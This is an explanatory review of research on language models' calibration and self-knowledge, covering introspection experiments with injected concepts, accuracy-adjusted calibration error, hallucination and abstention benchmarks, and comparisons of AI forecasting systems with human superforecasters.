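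Across all the models tested without reasoning, newer ones tracked other players better, but self-knowledge showed no trend with general ability or release date. When asked in words whether they knew, seven of the weakest models scored 74%, higher than the stronger ones. With written reasoning, self-knowledge was better in newer and more capable models, and the best scores were close to perfect. In one example, GPT-5 passed when it had to answer immediately, but when it could reason, it noted that the others might have moved things after it left, and asked B.

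Ackerman's comparison may exaggerate how much worse models are at tracking their own knowledge than at tracking B's. In the tasks about B's knowledge, the story describes the change that B missed. In the self-knowledge task, any change happens out of the model's sight, so the story doesn't mention it. Models may just be worse at allowing for events that the story leaves out. A fairer comparison would send B and the model out of the room together, leave C and D inside, and ask whether B still knows what is in the box. If models failed that too, the weakness would not be specific to self-knowledge.

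Not knowing what happened in a room is also different from not knowing a fact. But the game does show that a model can fail to notice its own ignorance, even when the rules describe how that ignorance arises. A model must notice that it doesn't know something before it can sensibly abstain.

### Injected thoughts

Other researchers test whether models can report what is happening inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a vector for a concept to a model's activations, much as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did with their "think vector", and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Nothing in the text hints at the concept, so a model that names it must be getting the information from its altered activations.

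Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. According to *Introspection or entropy*, they noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings. Some models could also use a record of their earlier intentions to tell their own words from words that Lindsey had inserted into their responses. Lindsey calls this ability real but "highly unreliable".

A model can answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought without having detected one. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and then asked it questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount as when they asked about injected thoughts, so the model had become more inclined to say yes to any question. Lindsey ran a similar check on the Claude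 models and found no such bias.

The model might also detect that something is odd without identifying what. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) therefore added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often reported these trials as injections too. When they were given "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference.

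In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of such experiments and reran several on a wide range of models. He examined whether models' answers are affected by their habit of denying that they have mental states because they are AI systems. This habit could hide a real ability, but it could also make a model look careful by keeping its false alarms low. Shiller then tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. He finds the results "fairly messy" and thinks other explanations can account for much of the apparent self-knowledge. The most plausible cases are in models that only their developers can examine fully, so he puts the burden of proof on researchers at those companies.

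That judgement seems fair for the open models. It is less decisive for Claude, which passed the yes-bias check, so the explanation that works for Llama may not apply to it. But Singh and colleagues could not run their third kind of trial on the Claude model that Lindsey tested, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it would pass that trial.

### Whether introspection grows with size

Hahami and colleagues avoided the yes-bias by showing a model several sentences, injecting a concept into one, and asking which. They then trained the models on this task. The table shows how often three sizes of Llama chose the right sentence:

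| Model | Best setting, untrained (chance 20%) | Average setting, untrained (chance 10%) | Average setting, trained (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20% or less | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | about 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | about 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Before training, larger models did better, though their advantage was small when averaged across layers and injection strengths. After training, the order reversed and the smallest model did best, so a small model can learn the task too.

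The training may teach only a narrow skill. The trained 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging which of two injections was stronger rose from 30% to only 52%, about what guessing would score (50%). *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling* (Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman) reports that a small model learned to detect injections with 100% accuracy and name the concept with 84% accuracy, but this training transferred only slightly to other tests of self-modelling.

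Among larger models the pattern is less clear. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that a search across layers and injection strengths found no case meeting Lindsey's strict standard, in a model about fifty times the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey found that trends across models were complex and depended on post-training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise credit the ability mostly to post-training, and found that models detected injections best when playing the assistant character that post-training gives them.

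The newest models are not obviously more accurate about themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell them. They identified their family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 rated themselves about equally capable, and web access and the chance to test themselves barely changed models' estimates. Variengien suspects that models' ideas about themselves come more from what people wrote about earlier models than from their own performance.

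### Telling self-knowledge from habits of speech

People often write about their own doubts and feelings, so a model can learn to write "I'm not sure" where a person would. A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* calls this training in acting. A model's reports are evidence of more than imitation only if they change when its internal state changes and the input text stays the same.

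*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, sets a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same computation or less. They found that models could seem to know their own temperature setting, which controls how random their word choices are, without meeting this standard.

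Felix Binder and colleagues came closer to such a test in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on records of that behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, so it seemed to have information about itself that was not in the records. But the models struggled to predict long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help them with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

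Singh and colleagues think that even this would not show introspection in the strong sense, because a model might predict its answer by silently starting to produce it. They want evidence of a separate process inside the model that represents the model's own states. That demand is too strict for someone who only wants reliable confidence estimates, because a model that can predict its own answer has useful information about itself, whether or not that counts as introspection.

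A language model could be well calibrated without a model of its own mind, because it could learn which kinds of question are usually hard. Kadavath and colleagues compared two similar models, and the results suggested that each also had a little information specific to itself. Repeating that comparison at several sizes within one family would show whether this self-knowledge grows with scale or larger models only get better at spotting hard questions.

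## Whether larger models are better calibrated

On most tests, a larger model has a lower calibration error than a smaller one from the same family. The larger model also gets more answers right, and that alone lowers the calibration error of an overconfident model. A lower calibration error can therefore mean that a model is better at estimating whether its answers are correct, or only that it makes fewer mistakes.

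### How accuracy gets into the score

Suppose two models attach a confidence of 90% to every answer they give. One is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Each model's answers all fall into a single confidence group, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is just the gap between confidence and accuracy:

stronger model: |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.10

weaker model: |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.40

The stronger model also has the better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.41. But both models express confidence in exactly the same way, and neither helps a user decide which answers to check. The stronger model's 90% is closer to its actual accuracy, which matters to someone choosing between the two, but this isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

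Yang and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They compared eight pairs of models on five tests. When two models differed more in accuracy, the more accurate one tended to have a larger advantage in ECE (the two gaps had a correlation of −0.67). They then compared each pair again in three ways that control for accuracy.

Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This left 78% of the questions in a typical comparison.

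Distribution alignment keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. To bring a model with accuracy a down to a lower accuracy b, the weights are

right answers: b / a

wrong answers: (1 − b) / (1 − a)

In the example, each of the stronger model's right answers gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each wrong answer gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones count as 50 and the 20 wrong ones also count as 50. The model's accuracy becomes 50%, its confidence is still 90%, and its ECE rises to 0.40, the same as the weaker model's.

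Candidate alignment pools both models' answers to a question and asks each model to rate all of them. Both models then rate the same answers, but the task has changed because each model now rates the other's answers as well as its own.

Reweighting to match accuracy can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose one model always gives 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while another always gives 50% and is right half the time. Reweighting the stronger model down to 50% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.30 and leaves the weaker model's at zero. Reweighting the weaker model up to 80% would instead give the weaker model the ECE of 0.30. Yang and colleagues bring the stronger model down, which tends to put it at a disadvantage. If the ranking reverses, accuracy was affecting the original ranking, but the smaller model is not necessarily better calibrated.

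### Small and large models at equal accuracy

The size comparisons used Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The ranking of the small and large models reversed in 0% to 53% of cases, depending on how the researchers measured confidence and controlled for accuracy.

Results from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic problem-solving, show what lies behind this. The models stated their confidence as a number. If they were overconfident at every level, their average confidence was their accuracy plus their ECE:

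| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | ECE at the smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% | 0.448 | 94% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.6% | 0.230 | 95% | 0.436 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% | 0.573 | 89% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.6% | 0.285 | 86% | 0.402 |

The Qwen models closely match the made-up example. Both were about 94% confident, and the larger one's ECE was half as high because it was more accurate. After reweighting, its lead nearly disappeared. Llama 70B was slightly less confident than Llama 8B despite being far more accurate, and it kept more than half of its lead after reweighting, even though that comparison is biased against the stronger model. So Llama's improvement on this test seems to include better estimates of whether its answers are correct.

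Across all five tests, the result depends on how one measures confidence. For Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 together, the published tables give ten comparisons per method:

| Measure of confidence | Larger model has lower ECE | Larger model has lower ECE after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10, with 2 ties |
| P(True) | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

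Even before any correction, agreement between repeated answers shows no advantage for the larger models. The advantage is clearest in stated confidence.

The reweighted figures for GPT-OSS are little help in judging the effect of size. The tables give each model the same reweighted scores here as in a separate comparison with its own low-effort mode, so the reweighting does not equalize accuracy between the two sizes. On MMLU-Pro, though, the two models were almost equally accurate before reweighting, at 86.7% and 88.2%, so their raw scores can be compared fairly. The larger model had a slightly lower ECE for stated confidence (0.063 against 0.079), a higher ECE for P(True) (0.218 against 0.162), and the same ECE for repeated answers.

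Many of the reversals also depend on which questions were drawn. Yang and colleagues found 265 reversals in 720 comparisons, counting both ECE and Brier scores. When they repeatedly redrew the questions at random, only 122 of those reversals appeared in at least 95% of the redraws. There is good evidence that accuracy explains much of the larger models' lead, but weaker evidence that any particular small model is better calibrated than its larger relative.

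The same problem affects claims about reasoning. Yang and colleagues compared models with their written reasoning switched on and off, or set to high and low effort, and rankings reversed in up to 65% of cases. On a set of reasoning puzzles, switching reasoning on doubled Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 38.5% to 77% and cut its ECE from 0.554 to 0.160. The model's implied confidence was about 93% either way, so its ECE fell because it solved more puzzles, not because its confidence changed.

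### Base models start out calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were well calibrated. They too used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error for base models that answered directly. Even most models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. One exception was the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 when it had to answer arithmetic problems in full sentences.

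Accuracy limits the calibration error of overconfident models, which include many of the post-trained ones. A model that is always certain has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, so a model that is right 90% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 10 points on average. Calibration error therefore has to fall as overconfident models approach perfect accuracy. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relationship between accuracy and calibration.

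The improvement Kadavath and colleagues found with size was on lettered options rather than freely worded answers, so both findings can be true. A small model might handle the lettered format badly and still vary its own answers about as much as it should.

These plots do not measure discrimination, so a larger base model might still be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Calibration over a long text

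A different notion of calibration applies to whole passages of writing. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, compare how surprising a model finds its own text with how surprising it finds text by people. If p(text) is the probability the model gives to a passage,

entropy = average of −log p(text) over passages the model writes

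log loss = average of −log p(text) over passages people write

The model is calibrated in this sense if the two are equal. Its writing tends to become incoherent if its entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low. This doesn't measure whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right, because the model isn't answering questions.

Earlier work had found that the entropy of the text a model generates starts out close to the model's log loss but rises as the text gets longer. A model is trained to continue text written by people, but when it writes, it continues its own text, including any odd words it has produced, and the errors build up.

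To predict how quickly more data would help, Cao and colleagues analysed a simplified model that goes off the rails whenever it produces a word it saw only once in training. Its chance of doing so equals the share of the training text made up of such words, much as the share of facts seen once set the error rate in Kalai and Vempala's proof. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With m words of training text, the share seen only once is then proportional to

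m^(1/α − 1)

In ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and extra data hardly reduces the share, because a larger collection adds new rare words as well as more examples of the old ones. Computer code repeats itself more. With α = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, and ten times as much data cuts the share by more than half.

Cao and colleagues then measured the gap between entropy and log loss in 19 base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. If data and model size grow together, the theory predicts these exponents for the gap as models get larger:

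| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Measured, Pythia and Llama 2 | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion (10¹⁰) times as much data at an exponent of −0.10, and about 700 times as much at −0.35. The newer families' figures are a little better for prose, but a tenfold increase in size would still remove only about a quarter of the error. Cao and colleagues suspect that better data late in pretraining explains the improvement, but most of the developers have not published the details.

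The match between theory and measurement is encouraging, but it covers only three kinds of text. The formula strictly applies only when α is above 1, so the small positive figure for Wikipedia is best read as zero.

Chatbots write long, coherent replies despite this because developers correct for it. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely words rarer, and instruction training has a similar effect. Both lower entropy but raise log loss, so the model's writing covers less of the variety in human text. The temperature that removed the error was similar at every model size, another sign that larger models had much the same problem as smaller ones.

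### Hard tests and easy tests

Most people use finished products and ask them in words how sure they are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models this way in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had registered most of their analysis in advance. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

That average does not show the hard-easy effect, a pattern known from studies of people. Models were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and almost all were underconfident on easy ones, such as school science questions. The effect appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and 86% confident, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 97% of the time and 82% confident.

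As models improve, a fixed test gets easier for them, so they should shift from overconfidence towards underconfidence even if their self-judgement stays the same. The weakest model can then have the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). On the science questions, Llama 3.1 8B had 91% accuracy, 95% confidence and an ECE of 0.05, while o3 had 98% accuracy, 83% confidence and an ECE of 0.15.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts when they will die, and states how likely the prediction is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability from US government life tables. On average, the models were 34% confident with a one-year margin, when the real probability was 10%, and 81% confident with a 20-year margin, when it was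 92%.

LifeEval also keeps accuracy nearly equal, because even a perfect guesser would average only 56.8%:

| Models | Average score | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a chat model) | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (a chat model) | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |

The reasoning models guessed lifespans only slightly better than the chat models but judged their chances of being right much better. Their confidence also followed the real probability more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48. Fewer errors can't explain this, so it is evidence of better self-assessment.

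Memorization might explain some of the advantage. More than 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs that the model had memorized the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 showed almost no such signs, and their ECEs were still only 0.04 and 0.06. The two groups contain different models, so the advantage could come from reasoning, other differences in training, or both.

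Llama 70B was more accurate than Llama 8B on this test but worse calibrated, because its confidence rose more than its accuracy. The larger model was better calibrated on another test, with an ECE of 0.14 compared with 0.20. That test held accuracy fixed by having models rate ready-made answers, about half of them false, that the researchers presented as the model's own. Newer models were not always better calibrated. Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident in these answers on average, while the older Sonnet 3.7 was 60% confident.

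### Humanity's Last Exam

A test can also be hard by design. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 2,500 expert questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). They accepted a question only if several leading models answered it incorrectly or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. This selection built in low accuracy, which makes severe overconfidence more likely.

The exam's calibration error is a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging, so that large gaps count for more:

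calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (accₖ − confₖ)² )

When the exam first came out, models scored under 10% with calibration errors above 80 points. By August 2025 the most accurate model scored 25.3% with an error of 50. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the older results include two models with almost the same accuracy, 21.6% and 20.3%, and very different calibration errors, 72 and 34. If they had claimed to be certain of every answer, their errors would have been 78 and 80, so the first was almost as badly calibrated as possible, while the second was much better calibrated. As on LifeEval, the difference came from something other than accuracy.

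The same limit is a reason for caution about progress on this exam. A model that gets 70% of the questions right would have a calibration error of only 30 points even if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. We would therefore expect the error to fall steadily over the years as accuracy improved, even if models kept reporting full confidence every time.

### What a low hallucination rate means

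Instead of asking for a percentage, a tester can watch whether a model declines to answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put 6,000 factual questions to models, in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions say to answer only when confident. The test reports three figures, based on the numbers of correct (c), partly correct (p) and incorrect (i) answers and of abstentions (a):

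accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, was third at 8%.

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or answering in part. A model that never answers therefore has a perfect rate of zero. A model that is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 90 right is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it didn't abstain on any of the ten it missed.

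Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its accuracy and net score. The difference between them, 79 − 67 = 12%, is the share of questions it got wrong. It failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%. Yet about 87% of its full answers were right. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and a model that knows a lot will do so often.

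LFM3-1.7B's 8% means that it answered at most 8% of all questions incorrectly. How many it answered in total also depends on how many it got right. As a rough guide, LFM2.5-8B, an older model from the same family with 8 billion parameters, got 8.7% right on an earlier version of the test. If LFM3-1.7B did as well, it would have answered about 9% of questions correctly and 7% incorrectly, and given no answer or only a partial one to the other 84%. LFM3-1.7B has fewer parameters, so it may well have got fewer right and answered even less often.

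A model can score fairly well by answering very few questions. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have scored zero in 2025, placing it fourth out of 36. No model came close to that at the time, and even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. In a later ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

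Silence can still reflect self-knowledge if a model chooses the right moments for it. Figures in Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* allow a rough check, because LFM2.5-8B replaced an earlier model of the same size:

| | LFM2-8B | LFM2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| Hallucination rate | 92.5% | 36.5% |
| Questions answered, right or wrong | 93% | 42% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 8% | 21% |

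The newer model's accuracy rose slightly, whereas it would have dropped to about 3% if the model had declined to answer a random half of the questions. So the model either learned to abstain mainly where it would have been wrong, or learned new facts in the extra training, which included more pretraining and reinforcement learning. The improvement did not require more parameters. Without suitable training, a small model can guess as readily as any other. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports a net score of −83 for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, from the same family, so that model answered at least 83% of the questions wrongly.

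Among the top-ranked models, most of the visible progress is in knowledge. In November 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus led on net score with 4.8 and was right on 36% of questions, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. A year later Fable 5.2 was right on more than twice as many, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions from the test. Its hallucination rate was no lower, but it makes far fewer errors, and users can trust its answers much more. It is still unclear whether it is better at recognising the questions it can't answer. To find out, testers could make each model answer the questions it had declined and count how many it gets right.

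## What forecasts of real events show about calibration

Forecasts of future events show how well a model judges its own uncertainty when it can't have memorised the answer, as it may have on tests of factual knowledge. By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. But these systems also search the news, average many attempts and correct the resulting probabilities, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how well calibrated the underlying language model is.

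Waiting for events takes time, so many researchers ask about past events and try to hide later news from the model. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, found that later news is surprisingly hard to hide. When they searched for information on a company's shares with a cutoff date of July 2024, the search service returned a price from July 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b seemed to forecast exceptionally well until they discovered that 17% of its searches had leaked later news, affecting 57% of the questions.

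### What a Brier score mixes together

Most forecasting studies report the Brier score. The split introduced earlier for right and wrong answers works for events too:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution is the credit for sorting events into groups with different rates of occurrence. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same 200 events, half of which happen. Ana always says 50%. Ben says 90% for 100 of the events, and 80 of those happen. He says 10% for the other 100, and 20 of those happen. Cleo forecasts a different set of events, a tenth of which happen, and always says 10%.

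| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Ben is overconfident and Ana is perfectly calibrated, but Ben has the better Brier score because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Cleo can't do this, but she has the best score of all because her events are more predictable. So when a model's Brier score improves, it may have become better calibrated or better informed, or it may have faced easier questions.

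*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. On 1,367 events, leading models had about the same Brier scores as the market but lower calibration errors. Since the Brier score also depends on how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, the market was presumably better at that.

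### ForecastBench and the approach to parity

The best-known contest between models and people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and Wikipedia pages. One was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain swimming record a month later. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally.

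Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from how well other forecasters did.

The human standard comes from superforecasters, people with long records of unusually accurate predictions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.131 for the older GPT-4. The median forecast of the general public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they were projected to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.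 A later update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017 and projected parity in the same month.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top AI entry, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI (p = 0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. These p-values mean that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The institute called parity "likely" and said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

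It also planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

Much of the criticism comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human scores date from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better than individuals, and they had little chance to update their forecasts. The institute had made part of this point itself, warning that its comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. GPT-4.5, for example, had answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the two could be compared only through other models.

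A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* raises the opposite objection. The human score is the median of several superforecasters, which usually beats any one of them, while many of the AI entries are single models.

The choice of questions may also favour machines. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that dataset questions suit systems that can look up a lot of data and calculate base rates. The institute agrees, so it gives more weight to Cassi's lead on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

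### How far the market price can carry a forecaster

ForecastBench's main contest also gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices, and 26 of the 122 matched exactly.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well pure copying would score. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 50 to someone who always says 50% and 100 to a perfect forecaster. These were the figures for market questions in August 2026:

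| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, price hidden (median) | 51.5 |
| The same kind of runs, price shown (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on deadline day | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

When the institute ran models without giving them the market price, their forecasts were barely better than always answering 50%. Models that were given the price still scored worse than they would have by copying it. Cassi's system scored well above both baselines that copy the price, so copying alone can't explain its lead. The superforecasters had also seen the price.

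Luck is harder to exclude, because in a field of hundreds some entries will beat the market by chance. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) would both count as significantly better if tested alone, which Dominus thinks is fair because others had singled them out beforehand. That reason is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for ranking first on largely the same questions.

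Comparing index scores from different dates can also be misleading. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts hadn't changed. To calculate the index, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of its market questions back to the adjusted score, and that average had risen by more than a third. Someone who compared Cassi's 76.6 in August with the superforecasters' 80.3 in April would wrongly conclude that people were still ahead.

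Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed the advantage of seeing the price and the overlap between entries' margins of error. The institute told him that the price on deadline day is the right standard for systems with tools, since they can look it up. He mainly objects to how other people quote the scores.

### Live contests on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by giving people and bots the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, as Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions, with up to three days for each. Their opponents were the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

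100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

so a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

| Contest | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
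| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3% and not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment had pointed to the professionals' large victories in earlier contests, but the two 2026 contests do not support its case.

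The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he judged that they were close, though by then he was working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI systems now equal or beat top people on traditional questions. He adds that most of these systems are specialised and that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind them.

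### What a forecasting system adds to its model

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster shows how much a system can add to a language model. In most tests, it ran OpenAI's o3 ten times on each question. In each run, the model chose what to search for and produced a probability. A "supervisor" language model then looked for disagreements between the runs and searched again to settle them. Finally, a formula corrected the combined probability.

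Alur and colleagues measured the effect of these steps on 498 ForecastBench questions:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, one run | 0.1182 |
| Search, average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Search, ten runs and supervisor | 0.1125 |
| With the final correction | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 |

So the system did better than the superforecasters only at the last step, and the difference was not statistically significant. Search helped far more on live markets. On 64 questions still open when the system forecast them, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without search. The score without search was worse than it would have been if the system had always forecast 50%.

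The final correction is a form of Platt scaling, the S-shaped adjustment described earlier. It multiplies the log odds of each forecast by a constant:

ln(new p / (1 − new p)) = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p))

A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 85% becomes 95%, and 50% stays the same. Alur and colleagues took the value √3 from earlier theoretical work rather than fitting it to these questions.

### What the correction says about the model

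The correction moves every forecast away from 50% without changing their order. It adds no information about any event, so the improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1076 came from better calibration. The uncorrected forecasts were too cautious. Alur and colleagues describe runs in which the model forecast 95% when the outcome was already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. They suspect that preference training teaches models to hedge.

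Averaging can also make forecasts too cautious. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two forecasters each find a different, independent clue that raises it to 70%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds to get (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, or 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. The same correction helped the superforecasters, whose scores were best with a multiplier of 1.72, close to √3. The AIA Forecaster's best multiplier was higher, at 2.27, so its model may have hedged more than people do, but much of the need for correction probably came from combining forecasts.

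Alur and colleagues conclude that language models in general "hedge too much", but other studies don't support this. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) plotted calibration curves and found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they thought likely. Qwen-32B was almost certain of some events that happened only half the time. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but its accuracy dropped sharply above that. Changing the prompt could reverse the error. Given a narrative prompt, two Claude Sonnet models gave about a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time.

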